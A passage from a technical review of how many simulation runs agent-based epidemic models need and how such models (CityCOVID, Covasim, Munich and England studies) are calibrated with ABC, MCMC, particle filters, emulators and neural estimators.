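Suppose 100 runs give a standard deviation of 120 admissions, and the hospital needs to know the average to within 15 admissions. The 95% margin of error after 100 runs is 23.5 admissions, which is too wide. The formula gives a total of 246 runs, so the team runs another 146.

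Bicher, Wastian and colleagues (2022), in *Review on Monte Carlo Simulation Stopping Rules*, tested a rule of this kind on a simulated epidemic that spreads across a grid of 400 cells. They measured the largest number of cells infectious at once, which averaged 17.7. About one run in twelve had no outbreak. They set the rule to estimate the average to within 2 of the true value with 95% confidence, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The rule stopped after 178 runs on average. Its estimate was off by more than 2 in 548 of the repetitions, slightly more than the 500 expected at 95% confidence.

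They also tried a stricter rule based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It missed only once in 10,000 attempts but needed 932 runs on average. For most forecasts, the less strict rule is the better choice because it saves four-fifths of the computing and fails 5.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Starting with 100 runs makes it unlikely that the sample will miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in twelve has no outbreak, the first ten runs have a 42% chance of all producing outbreaks, which would make s too small. The chance is 7% with 30 runs and about one in 6,000 with 100. A team with a slow model may have to start with 30 and accept the risk.

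Different outputs of the same model can need very different numbers of runs. *SPSC* (2019) used a pilot batch to calculate how many runs were needed for a simulation of predators and prey. The result was 1,219 runs for one of the two animal populations and 3,600 for the other.

In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) propose a different rule, the Ω test. They want to replace tests of statistical significance, because with enough runs even a trivial difference between two policies becomes significant. The modeller starts with at least 30 runs, then adds one at a time and recalculates the variance divided by the mean. The modeller stops when this ratio has changed by less than a threshold, Ω, for a set number of runs in a row.

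That objection is sound, but the Ω test doesn't measure the remaining error. The variance can settle while the average is still too uncertain for the decision. The ratio also depends on the units. Counting admissions in thousands makes it a thousand times smaller, so the runs meet the same threshold sooner. A tolerance of 15 admissions avoids both problems and keeps the team from treating a difference of two admissions as important.

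To check how precisely the runs estimate a quantile, the modeller can rank them from highest to lowest. Out of 1,000 runs, about 25 should exceed the true 97.5% quantile, and the actual number will be between 15 and 35 about 95% of the time. The true quantile therefore probably lies between the 35th-highest and 15th-highest results. If these results are too far apart, the modeller needs more runs. The modeller doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the distribution to use this method.

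### What COVID-19 modellers used

Bicher and colleagues complain that modellers often choose the number of runs, "probably some suitable power of ten", without any justification. In COVID-19 work, 50 was a popular choice. Chen and colleagues averaged EpiHiper's projections for round 13 over 50 replicates and gave no reason for the number alongside the results. If a state's total infections had a standard deviation of 20% across runs, the average of 50 runs would have a standard error of 2.8%, which is precise enough to compare most states. But 50 runs would be too few for the outer quantiles, or for rare patterns such as a variant reaching one Kansas county months late.

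Gaudou and colleagues did test their choice of 50 runs, but on an epidemic without interventions, and they expected more variation once they added policies.

*COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management*, a study of Salzburg in Austria, used six runs per scenario. It gives two reasons: each run took two to four hours, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) had settled by the second run. The computing time is a real constraint, but the second reason is weak. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to 30 times the estimate from two runs. With six runs, the range is still 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, and the 95% margin of error on the average is about as large as the estimated standard deviation.

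*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19, so a few examples can't establish how many runs were typical. For tuberculosis, Bui, Hughes and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of runs in 26 papers in *Agent-based modelling of Mycobacterium tuberculosis transmission*. They could not find it for 16 of the papers, and in the other 10 it ranged from 100 to 1,600 per parameter set.

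### Why more runs cannot correct a biased model

Extra runs bring the average closer to what the model predicts, which may not be what happens. If the model's true average differs from reality by a fixed bias, the typical error of the estimate is:

```
√(bias² + s² / n)
```

Suppose a model predicts 20% too few deaths because it leaves out care homes, and single runs vary by 20%. The typical error is 28% with one run, 21% with ten, 20.1% with 100, and still 20% with 10,000. The extra runs also make the result more misleading, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. The margin from one run, 39% either side, would probably include the real total, but the 4% margin from 100 runs almost certainly excludes it.

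In CovidSim, chance changed national death totals by only about 5%. Averaging ten runs leaves an error from chance of roughly 1.6%, and averaging a thousand would reduce that to 0.16%. But more runs would not have narrowed the much larger spread that Edeling and colleagues found when they varied the parameters.

*Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* handles this problem by limiting its claims. The study simulated a million people, ran each scenario with 50 seeds and reported the medians. It did not sample parameter values at random, because nobody knew how the virus would evolve and the resulting ranges would look misleadingly precise. It compared vaccination strategies across several possible epidemics, tested the parameters separately, and described its totals as indicative guides, not predictions.

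## Fitting the model to data

Better parameter values can improve a forecast more than extra replicates can, but finding them usually takes more computing than the forecast itself. Modellers can't tell which values fit the data without running the model, so calibration includes runs with values that turn out not to fit, while the forecast needs only those that do.

Doctors can measure some parameters in patients, such as the time from infection to symptoms, but others are much harder to observe. Ozik and colleagues name two in CityCOVID, their model of Chicago: the hourly probability that an infectious person infects someone in the same place, and the effect of masks and distancing, which changes over time. Modellers have to infer such values from their consequences, mainly hospital use and deaths.

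### Why modellers can't calculate the likelihood

Statisticians usually fit a model through its likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the observed data with a given set of parameter values. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, for example, the likelihood is highest when the chance of heads is 70%. In an epidemic, many different chains of infection could lead to the same hospital admissions, and the likelihood has to include all of them:

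```
P(data | θ) = sum over every history h of  P(data | h, θ) × P(h | θ)
```

Here θ is the set of parameter values and h is one complete history of who caught the virus and when. Ten people followed for 30 days have 31¹⁰ possible histories, or about 820 trillion, since each person could catch the virus on any of the 30 days or not at all. For the 2.7 million people in CityCOVID over 69 days, the number of possible histories has about five million digits. The SEIR equations avoid this problem because they produce only one epidemic for each set of parameter values.

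Nobody can calculate the sum for a city, but an agent-based model can produce histories one at a time, each with the right probability. Calibration methods therefore simulate epidemics and compare them with the data. The cost is:

```
calibration cost = parameter sets tried × replicates per set × cost per run
```

A CityCOVID run takes 13 core-hours, so trying 1,000 parameter sets with ten replicates each takes 130,000 core-hours. A forecast of 100 runs with the fitted values then takes 1,300 core-hours, a hundredth as much.

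The number of parameter sets to test grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters. Testing five values of each of four parameters in every combination takes 625 parameter sets. With nine parameters it takes almost 2 million, and running ten replicates of each would use about 254 million core-hours. That is more than five weeks on all 281,000 cores of Theta, the Argonne National Laboratory supercomputer that the CityCOVID team used. Faster models can be run more times, and one calibration of Covasim took 100,000 runs.

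### Adjusting by hand and minimising a loss

The simplest method is to run the model, compare its output with the data, change a parameter and try again. A modeller who knows the program well may need only a few dozen runs, and can use knowledge that isn't in the data, such as a hospital changing its admission rules. But the result is a single set of parameter values with no measure of uncertainty. The modeller usually stops at the first good fit, and a colleague who started from different values might have stopped at a different one.

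Optimisation automates the search. The team defines a loss, a number that measures how far a simulated epidemic is from the data, such as the sum of the squared daily errors. An algorithm tries some parameter sets, picks new ones that are likely to have a lower loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Ozik and colleagues gave recent errors more weight because they wanted forecasts. An error from 30 days ago counted 55% as much as today's for hospital beds and 21% as much for deaths.

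The loss varies by chance between runs, so a parameter set may have the lowest loss only by luck. If 1,000 parameter sets were equally good, with an average loss of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between runs, running each set once would give a lowest loss of around 35. The set that produced it would look far better than the rest. With ten replicates of each, the lowest average would be around 80. The CityCOVID team ran every candidate at least ten times for this reason. Even so, their first estimate of how well the model could fit was too optimistic, and the estimated fit worsened before it stabilised.

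That team also minimised two losses, because the parameter values that best reproduce deaths may not best reproduce hospital use. They kept every parameter set that no other set beat on both. This gives a range of compromises, but no estimate of how probable each one is.

To estimate how probable different parameter values are, modellers can assume that the gaps between the model's average and the data follow a normal distribution, which turns the loss into an approximate likelihood. They can then use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes a small change to the current parameter values at each step. It accepts the change if the fit improves, and sometimes if the fit gets worse, so over many steps it samples most often near the most probable values.

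*Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* calibrated CityCOVID in 50,000 steps, using a fast approximation in place of the model. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel. At six minutes per step, the real model would have needed about 200 days, even with all the replicates for a step running at once. Averaging 50 replicates per step would have used 32.5 million core-hours.

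In *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference*, Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2025) say that they ignore CityCOVID's randomness and fit the average of 50 runs with different random seeds. The real epidemic happened once, so it should differ from the model's average even if every parameter is correct. Their normal approximation treats these differences as separate errors each day. But an epidemic that starts a week late by chance is off for months, and treating that delay as dozens of independent errors can make the parameters look more certain than they are.

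### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, needs no formula for the likelihood. In its basic form, the modeller starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called the prior, and then:

1. Draws a set of parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Runs the model with those values.
3. Measures the distance between the simulated data and the real data.
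4. Keeps the parameter set if the distance is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise rejects it.
5. Repeats until enough sets have passed.

The accepted parameter sets approximate the posterior, which is the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given the data. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) accounts for randomness between runs even with one run per set. If one set comes close to the data with one seed in 10 and another with one seed in 100, the first will pass ten times as often, in proportion to how plausible it is.

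Fitting the model with random draws wastes most of the runs. If 1% of parameter sets are accepted, collecting 300 takes 30,000 runs. With nine parameters, if the data narrow each one to a fifth of its starting range, only about one random draw in 2 million falls within all nine narrower ranges.

Sequential ABC wastes fewer runs by working in rounds. The first round uses a loose tolerance. The next round draws from the sets that passed, changes each one slightly and applies a tighter tolerance. Some regions now get more draws than the prior would have given them, so the algorithm corrects for this with weights:

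```
weight of θ = prior(θ) / Σⱼ wⱼ K(θ | θⱼ)
```

The sum runs over the sets accepted in the previous round, where wⱼ is the weight of set j and K(θ | θⱼ) is the probability density of reaching θ by changing set j. Values that the algorithm was likely to propose therefore count for less. Some teams first use history matching to discard regions of the prior that clearly can't fit the data.

The results depend on the tolerance and the distance measure. A loose tolerance accepts poor fits and makes the posterior too wide. A very tight one rejects nearly every run, including most runs with the correct parameter values, because chance alone makes those runs differ from the data.

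### CityCOVID on Theta

The CityCOVID team first used a sensitivity analysis to choose the nine parameters that most affected hospital use and deaths. These included the number of people infected at the start (60 to 190), the hourly probability of transmission (0.03 to 0.1) and the cut in activities outside the home (10% to 80%). The team then used sequential ABC to fit the model to Chicago's occupied hospital beds and deaths up to 3 June 2020, when the city began lifting its stay-at-home order. They later switched to a version of the algorithm that chose new parameter sets more efficiently and could resume after a computer failure.

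According to the fitted model, residents had given up 40% to 60% of their usual activities outside the home, and precautions such as masks and distancing had cut transmission by about 90%. The city's health department used these findings to brief aldermen on the need for continued precautions. The activity estimate can be checked against mobile-phone data, but there was no similar check on the transmission estimate. The prior also excluded any reduction in transmission below about 70%, so the estimate would have been large whatever the data showed.

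*Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* compares the ABC fit of nine parameters with its own MCMC fit of four. Both tended to overestimate hospitalisations and underestimate deaths. The paper concludes that hospital patients in CityCOVID die at a lower rate than real patients did. None of the nine parameters directly controls that rate, so a longer search would probably not have corrected these errors.

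According to the same paper, the ABC calibration took 420,000 core-hours, or about 13 for each of its 32,000 runs. Murgai and colleagues quote the same total but put a single run at about 100 CPU-hours. At that rate, the calibration would have taken 3.2 million CPU-hours.

Murgai and colleagues took the 100 hours from a different source, a set of conference slides by Robertson, Ray and Safta (2024), *Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Agent Based Model via PCA Based Surrogate Modeling*. One slide lists "100 CPU hrs per 70 day simulation" without naming a machine or explaining the figure. Another lists 3,000 "samples" for the ABC calibration, not 32,000 runs. The most likely explanation is that a sample is one parameter set with about ten replicates, since the team averaged over replicates. Ten or eleven runs at 13 core-hours each come to about 140 core-hours, close enough to 100 for a rounded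 figure on a slide. The totals also roughly agree, since 3,000 samples at 100 hours each come to 300,000 CPU-hours.

The slides don't confirm this, but 13 core-hours is the better figure for one run, because it comes from a stated total on a named computer and fits the developers' own timings. Murgai and colleagues also use the 100-hour figure as the running time of ExaEpi, a different simulator.

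### Munich in 2026

Bicker, Tomza and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled epidemiological and wastewater modeling at the urban scale*, used sequential ABC on a model of Munich's 1.5 million residents in the first COVID-19 wave. They took most parameters from the literature and fitted four:

- a factor that scales transmission
- the date when precautions began to reduce transmission
- the size of that reduction
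- the share of residents infected at the start

The distance measured the weekly difference between simulated and estimated prevalence, the share of people infected. The estimates combined reported cases with antibody surveys because official counts missed many infections in the spring of 2020.

Each round continued until 300 runs had been accepted. The team used the results of the ninth round, which they reached after about 20,000 simulations and roughly 500 hours, or three weeks. Single rounds took up to about 135 hours, and later ones generally took longer because a smaller share of runs was accepted. By the end the acceptance rate was below 10%, so 300 accepted runs required more than 3,000 attempts. These hours are elapsed time on a computing cluster, so they aren't comparable with CityCOVID's 420,000 core-hours.

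To decide when to stop tightening the tolerance, Bicker and colleagues reran the accepted parameter sets in each round. The accepted runs necessarily got closer to the data as the tolerance tightened, but the repeat runs stopped improving by the ninth round. This showed that further tightening was mostly selecting runs that fit well by chance. The check is useful for any noisy model and takes only a few hundred extra runs per round.

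The data narrowed three of the parameters well, but the share infected at the start remained uncertain. The model also matched weeks 9 to 13, which the team had kept out of the fit. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because those weeks ran from late April to the start of June, after the first wave had subsided, and the model mainly had to continue an existing trend. The fit also used only citywide totals, and Bicker and colleagues warn that the simulated location of cases within Munich may not be realistic.

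### Different parameters, same curve

Several parameter sets can fit equally well when their differences cancel out, as with the infections at school and at work in the earlier example. In the MCMC calibration of CityCOVID, the rate of infection on exposure was strongly correlated with a second parameter, so keeping the fit meant raising both together. The second parameter is the probability of staying at home according to the paper's text, but the paper's table uses the same symbol for the date of the first infections. Either would make sense, because a virus that spreads more easily can cause the same number of deaths if more people stay at home or if it arrives later.

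Such parameter sets can give similar results for months and then very different projections. Suppose a city's reliable data begin during a lockdown, perhaps because tests were scarce earlier. In version A of a model, each case would infect 2.5 people in normal times, and the lockdown prevents 68% of transmission. In version B, each case would infect 4 people, and the lockdown prevents 80%. Both versions have a reproduction number of 0.8 during the lockdown, so they produce the same decline in cases.

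The city then relaxes its rules, which halves the effect of the lockdown:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number in lockdown | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Transmission prevented after relaxation | 34% | 40% |
| Reproduction number after relaxation | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| New cases in the fifth generation, from 100 | about 1,200 | about 8,000 |

Both versions would give the same forecast for next week if the lockdown stayed in place. A team that had kept only version A would have no warning that reopening could lead to 8,000 cases. With ABC or MCMC, the team can keep both versions, whereas hand-fitting and simple optimisation usually leave it with one. Data from before the lockdown would help distinguish the versions, but only if the team also knew when the virus had arrived.

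### Particle filtering

ABC and MCMC rerun the simulated epidemic from the first day for every parameter set. Particle filtering advances many simulated epidemics together and updates them as data arrive, which suits teams that must refit their model every week. Each simulated epidemic, called a particle, has its own parameter values and record of who is infected or immune.

For each week of data, the program advances every particle by one week and weights it by how probable the observed data would be if that particle were the real epidemic. It then resamples, drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which copies those that fit the data well and drops those that fit poorly. The copies then continue with new random numbers.

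In an example with four particles, hospitals report 110 admissions in the first week, and the reporting error has an assumed standard deviation of 20.

| Simulated admissions | Weight |
|---|---|
| 80 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 42.2% |
| 120 | 42.2% |
| 200 | 0.002% |

The fourth particle will almost certainly disappear. Running the remaining particles a few weeks past the latest data gives a forecast that includes both chance and parameter uncertainty.

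The main danger is particle collapse. Resampling copies existing parameter values but never creates new ones. If a tenth of the distinct parameter sets survive each week, 1,000 sets shrink to one in three weeks. This is easy to miss because the copies use different random numbers, so their curves still spread out. All the particles can also fit the data badly. If hospitals report 300 admissions and the two closest particles have 140 and 150, the second still gets 48 times the weight of the first.

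Slightly changing the parameters after each resampling keeps the particles varied, but it also adds uncertainty that doesn't come from the data. Using more particles also helps, but each one has to store the state of every person in the model. At Covasim's 1 kilobyte per agent, 1,000 copies of Chicago would take 2.7 terabytes of memory. *Data Assimilation for Robust UQ Within Agent-Based Simulation on HPC Systems* nevertheless proposes sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filtering, for agent-based models of new outbreaks, when officials can't wait long for results.

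### Searching for single runs that match

Fadikar and colleagues (2025) search for individual runs that match the data. They argue that it is unclear what it means for parameters to fit when the same parameters can produce very different epidemics. Each combination of parameters and random seed, however, produces exactly one epidemic, which can be compared with the data.

They tested this on CityCOVID with three parameters and a budget of 3,000 runs. The first 600 runs covered 20 parameter sets with 30 seeds each. The team then fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and seed. At each step, the algorithm drew 100 versions of the loss that were consistent with the results so far and ran the combination with the lowest loss in each. It also dropped unpromising candidates and added new ones near the best.

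Predicting from seeds only works if runs with the same seed resemble each other when the parameters change. In CityCOVID the seed determines who is infected first, so these runs share a starting point. But their random numbers may soon apply to different events, so the seed could become less informative as the epidemic goes on.

The competing method chose parameters by their average results and assigned seeds at random. The loss summed the daily relative errors in deaths and hospitalisations.

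| Loss below | Runs found by searching parameters and seeds | Runs found by the rival method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 52 | 1 |
| 20 | 149 | 53 |
| 30 | 698 | 923 |

The new method found many more close matches than the rival method, which found more loose ones. The new method's matches below 15 were also spread over a wide range of parameter values, so they preserve several explanations of the same data.

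A run may match the data by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one will get them all right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh. Similarly, a random seed that reproduced Chicago's deaths until June does not help predict chance events in July.

A run that matches the data can still provide a starting point for forecasts. The particular set of people it leaves infected and immune may be more realistic than the average of many runs that missed the data. Fadikar and colleagues suggest saving the state of such runs and continuing from there. The continuations should use many new random seeds, because following only the original seed would treat one possible future as the forecast. Matching the data only partly tests the saved state, since two runs with the same citywide deaths can have their infections in different neighbourhoods.

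The number of matches also can't serve as a probability. One parameter set might match the data with one seed in 10 and another with one in 1,000. ABC would accept the first a hundred times as often, but a search for matching seeds could return one run from each, making them seem equally plausible. A forecaster would have to estimate how often each parameter set matches and weight the runs accordingly.

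Fadikar and colleagues count only matches to past data in their main experiments, so their results don't show whether the matching runs predict better. A direct test would be to withhold the last few weeks of data, continue the matching runs with new random seeds, and compare their forecasts with those from an ordinary calibration that used the same number of runs.

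## Replacing simulation runs with faster approximations

Modellers can use three faster methods for much of the search for parameter values. An emulator predicts what the simulator would produce for given parameter values. A neural network can instead estimate parameter values directly from the observed data. A differentiable simulator is still the agent-based model itself, but written so that the computer can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the results.

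| Approach | Work done beforehand | Work left at forecast time | Original runs still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Training runs, then training | Searching for parameters with the emulator | Training runs, and usually more to check the fit and make the forecast |
| Direct estimation | Training runs across the whole plausible range, then training | One pass through the network | Training runs, and more to make the forecast |
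| Differentiable simulator | Rewriting the program | Running the simulator repeatedly and adjusting the parameters | At least one for every step of the search |

### Predicting the simulator's output

A common type of emulator is the Gaussian process. It starts from the simulator's results at n parameter sets, θ₁ to θₙ, and predicts the result at an untried set θ as a weighted sum:

```
prediction(θ) = α₁K(θ₁, θ) + α₂K(θ₂, θ) + … + αₙK(θₙ, θ)
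```

K measures how similar two parameter sets are. It equals 1 for identical sets and falls towards 0 as the sets become more different. The weights α come from fitting the formula to the training results. A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small near the training runs and grows with distance from them.

Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simulation runs, so it is slow for a noisy model that needs many replicates. O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, used a version whose fitting time depends on the number of different parameter sets instead of the number of runs. With 20 replicates of each of 50 sets, this reduces the main calculation by a factor of about 8,000 (20³). Their version also lets the amount of noise differ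 between parameter sets.

### History matching

O'Gara and colleagues used their emulators for history matching, which discards parameter values that can't plausibly reproduce the data. It works in waves:

1. Run the simulator at a few dozen parameter sets spread across the plausible range, with replicates of each.
2. Train emulators to predict a few outputs, such as total deaths by a certain date.
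3. Use the emulators to predict those outputs for a very large number of untried sets.
4. Calculate how implausible each set is and discard those above a cutoff.
5. Run the simulator at new sets from the region that is left, and repeat.

The implausibility of a parameter set θ is the gap between the data and the prediction, divided by the uncertainty:

```
I(θ) = |Y − μ(θ)| / √(σ²emulator + σ²model + σ²data)
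```

Y is the observed value and μ(θ) is the emulator's prediction. The three variances represent the emulator's uncertainty, the simulator's imperfect match to reality, and errors in the data. The usual cutoff is 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. When there are several outputs, the modeller uses the highest implausibility, so one bad mismatch is enough to discard a parameter set.

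Suppose a county recorded 300 deaths, and the emulator predicts 450 for some parameter set with a standard deviation of 60. If that is the only uncertainty, the implausibility is 2.5 and the modeller keeps the set. In the next wave, an emulator trained on runs closer to that set might still predict 450, but with a standard deviation of 40. The implausibility is then 3.75, and the modeller discards the set. The early emulators can therefore be rough, because their large standard deviations lower the implausibility of sets that can't yet be ruled out.

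The Covasim team's original calibration for King County, which includes Seattle, took over 100,000 runs. At 30 seconds per run, that is nearly 35 days of computing. O'Gara and colleagues recalibrated the same four parameters: transmission per contact, the fall in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March 2020, the fall in transmission in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get tested. They ran 50 parameter sets 25 times each in the first wave, then 50 new sets 20 times each in every later wave. The emulators checked a grid of 2.56 million sets in minutes, which would have taken almost two and a half years with Covasim.

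| Wave | Cutoff | Share of the grid left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.82% |

In the remaining region, the team trained two more emulators on the daily diagnoses and deaths. They then used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) to draw 10,000 parameter sets without running Covasim again. The whole study took 5,300 Covasim runs, or about 44 hours of computing at the same speed. When the team ran 50 of the fitted sets with new random seeds, the results matched diagnoses and deaths well, but active infections less well.

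The two calibrations had different aims, so the nineteenfold saving isn't quite a like-for-like comparison. The original team collected 15,092 individual runs that matched the data, each a combination of parameters and seed. The new team looked for parameter values that fit the data on average with any seed. When each team's parameters were used to continue the simulations into the summer of 2020, the original simulations followed the data more closely. The new ones had a sharp spike in infections after the stay-at-home order ended, then a faster fall in diagnoses.

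O'Gara and colleagues also set the variances for errors in the model and the data to zero, which makes history matching discard more parameter sets. In the example above, adding a standard deviation of 50 for model error would lower the implausibility from 3.75 to 2.3, and history matching would keep the set. They justify the zero variances by noting that many of the original Covasim runs had matched the data. But a model that matches past data can still have systematic errors, and a team that assumes it has none may become too confident about the parameters.

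### Two emulators of CityCOVID

CityCOVID is a harder case because each run takes about 13 core-hours. *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* describes an emulator trained on 700 parameter sets, each simulated with 50 random seeds and averaged. The curves for different parameters are so similar that weighted sums of four basic shapes reproduce them with a median error of 2%. A random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, predicts the four weights from the four parameters. The emulator's hospital and death curves had a median error of less than 5%.

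The team tested 100 of the fitted parameter sets by running them in CityCOVID itself. They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a set of predictions lies from the observed value, so lower is better. The new calibration did worse than the earlier ABC calibration on hospitalisations (48 versus 40) but better on deaths (35 versus 43), so neither was clearly better overall.

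In the same test, the observed values fell above the emulator's predictions about as often as below them, but the errors were much more lopsided when CityCOVID itself was run with the same parameters. A good fit in the emulator therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit in the simulator, so some of the simulator runs have to be used to check the emulator's results.

Robertson and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on the same 35,000 runs and reduced the median error to 2.5%. A full calibration with it took about 45 minutes on a laptop. With this more accurate emulator, the best-fitting times for the first infections clustered around 48, 72 and 96 hours, because CityCOVID introduces infections only at the start of a day. The random-forest calibration had shown no such clusters.

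Neither emulator can replace CityCOVID for forecasting. Both predict the average of 50 runs, so they leave out stochastic uncertainty. The Gaussian process covers 95 fixed days, from 2 March to 4 June 2020, and Robertson and colleagues say their design is unsuitable for extrapolating in time. To forecast admissions for mid-June, one would have to run CityCOVID with the fitted parameters.

### Emulating a likelihood

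Emulating every output becomes impractical when the data cover hundreds of places. In *On real-time calibrated prediction for complex model-based decision support in pandemics*, McKinley, Williamson and colleagues (2026) modelled COVID-19 in 338 local authority districts of England and Wales. They used a metapopulation model, which counts people by district, age group, commuting pattern and disease state, rather than an agent-based one. Their model was still too slow to calibrate in time to be useful during the pandemic.

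The team had daily deaths for 315 districts and hospital data for larger regions. Over 54 days, the district deaths alone come to about 17,000 numbers. The team ran a particle filter for each parameter set to estimate the likelihood of all the data together. The emulator therefore has to predict only the logarithm of that likelihood, rather than each number separately.

As in history matching, the team worked in waves and discarded clearly poor parameter sets. They kept a set if, according to the emulator, there was more than a 5% chance that its likelihood was at least a hundred-thousandth of the best found so far. Each wave used 200 parameter sets to train the emulator and 50 to check it, so ten waves took 2,500 runs of the filter. By the end, only about five parts in 100 trillion of the original parameter space remained.

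A run of the filter for the first 54 days of the English epidemic took 4.7 hours on average and up to 8.7 hours. The team ran the 250 runs in each wave at the same time, on 250 nodes of a computing cluster, but could start a wave only after the previous one had finished. Ten waves take roughly two to four days, plus the time to train the emulators. Using the filter inside an ordinary Markov chain would be impractical, since 10,000 steps of 4.7 hours would take more than five years.

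The fitted model reproduced the geography of the deaths fairly well, but its simulated epidemics overshot the data early on and matched them again later. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to the particle filter. Deaths lag behind infections, so a simulated epidemic can build up too many infections before the data reveal the error. With more particles, some would probably have stayed close to the data, but the model was too slow to run more. An emulator can reduce the number of times a team has to run a particle filter, but it can't correct errors in the filter's results.

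### A neural network inside the equations

Murgai and colleagues built an emulator that generates the full course of an epidemic. They kept the equations of a seven-compartment model but used a small neural network to calculate the contact rate from the number of people in each compartment. They call this a universal differential equation. The remaining equations still prevent the emulator from adding people to the population or moving anyone from dead to living.

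The emulator was trained on the average of several runs of the ExaEpi simulator for a single scenario. The scenario covered one well-mixed region over 89 days, with a lockdown on day 49. The table compares four ways of training the emulator, each repeated 100 times.

| Training method | Time per forecast | Mean squared error | Share of points inside ExaEpi's 10–90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21 seconds | 16.85 | 0.68 |
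| Short time windows | 23 seconds | 3.76 | 0.79 |
| Correction term | 31 seconds | 3.01 | 0.86 |
| Both | 32 seconds | 2.93 | 0.94 |

Training in short windows keeps early errors from building up over the 89 days. The correction term works differently, because it pulls the emulator towards ExaEpi's own results throughout the run:

```
du/dt = equations(u) + K × (y(t) − u)
```

Here u is the emulator's current state, y(t) is the average ExaEpi result at time t, and K sets how strongly the term moves u toward y(t). If the emulator has 500 infectious people, ExaEpi has 600 and K is 0.5 per day, the term adds infectious people at a rate of 50 a day. The 0.86 and 0.94 therefore come from emulators that receive the ExaEpi average they are meant to reproduce while they run. For a policy that nobody has simulated yet, there is no y(t) to supply. The best result without y(t) supplied during the run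 is 0.79.

Murgai and colleagues calculate coverage as the share of the emulator's predictions that fall inside the simulator's band. They describe the high coverage as well-calibrated uncertainty, but this measure does not test calibration. Coverage normally means the share of observed values that fall inside a forecast's interval, and an 80% interval should contain about 80% of them. An emulator that reproduced the simulator's median exactly would score 100% on Murgai and colleagues' measure without expressing any uncertainty.

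The study also tested the emulator only on the scenario used to train it, and compared it with a simulator, not observed data. This was an easy test, because an agent-based model differs least from ordinary equations in a single well-mixed region. A time of 20 to 35 seconds is also not especially fast, since Covasim simulates 100,000 people for 100 days, contact by contact, in 1.4 seconds.

### From case counts straight to parameters

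With an emulator, the modeller still has to search for parameters that fit. In *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by using a neural network to estimate the parameters directly. They simulated epidemics with known parameters and trained the network to estimate the contact rate, the probability of transmission and R0 from 60 days of daily cases, the population size and the recovery rate. The network processes the case series both forwards and backwards, so it can use the shape of the decline to interpret the growth.

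In a test on 5,000 new simulated epidemics, the faster method took 2.35 seconds to calibrate the model to each one, compared with 77.4 seconds for approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Its estimates of R0 were off by 0.06 on average, compared with 1.89 for ABC.

The comparison favors the network because it received the true recovery rate as an input, whereas ABC had to estimate it. ABC also ran for only 2,000 steps per epidemic, and the team discarded half of them as a warm-up. The median bias of ABC's R0 estimates was almost zero, which suggests that a subset of very poor fits caused most of the average error. A longer search might have avoided many of those fits.

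More contacts can offset a lower chance of transmission, so the network can't recover both from case counts alone. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues accept this and aim only for parameters that reproduce the curve. Such parameters are usually enough for a short forecast but not for comparing policies.

The network also returns a single parameter set, with no measure of its uncertainty. When the team applied both methods to real cases in Utah from March to May 2020, the network's prediction intervals were much narrower than those from ABC, partly because its 2,000 forecast runs all used the same parameters and varied only by chance. Neither method matched the early weeks well. The team suggest training perhaps 100 networks on resampled data to get a range of estimates, but this would multiply the training time.

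### Computing gradients through an epidemic

The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, so it speeds up a search by showing which way to adjust the parameters. Estimating it by changing each parameter in turn takes an extra run for every parameter. In a differentiable program, the computer can instead work backwards through the calculation and find the whole gradient at once, usually with as much computation as a few runs.

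Ordinary agent-based models have no useful gradient because infection is a yes-or-no event. For example, the program might infect the office worker with an 8.3% risk if a random number u is above 0.917. Raising her risk to 8.4% lowers the threshold to 0.916, but if u is 0.9, she stays healthy in both cases, so the computed slope is zero. For a few other agents, the same change would flip the result from healthy to infected, and the slope is undefined at that jump.

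One solution is to replace the yes-or-no draw with a smooth version:

```
infected = S( [ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(u / (1 − u))] / τ )
```

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, p is the risk, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. With u still at 0.9 and τ at 0.1, a risk of 8.3% gives 0.114 and a risk of 8.4% gives 0.128. A worker can't really be 11% or 13% infected, but these in-between values give the search a slope to follow. A smaller τ brings the results closer to a true yes or no, but makes most of the slopes almost zero.

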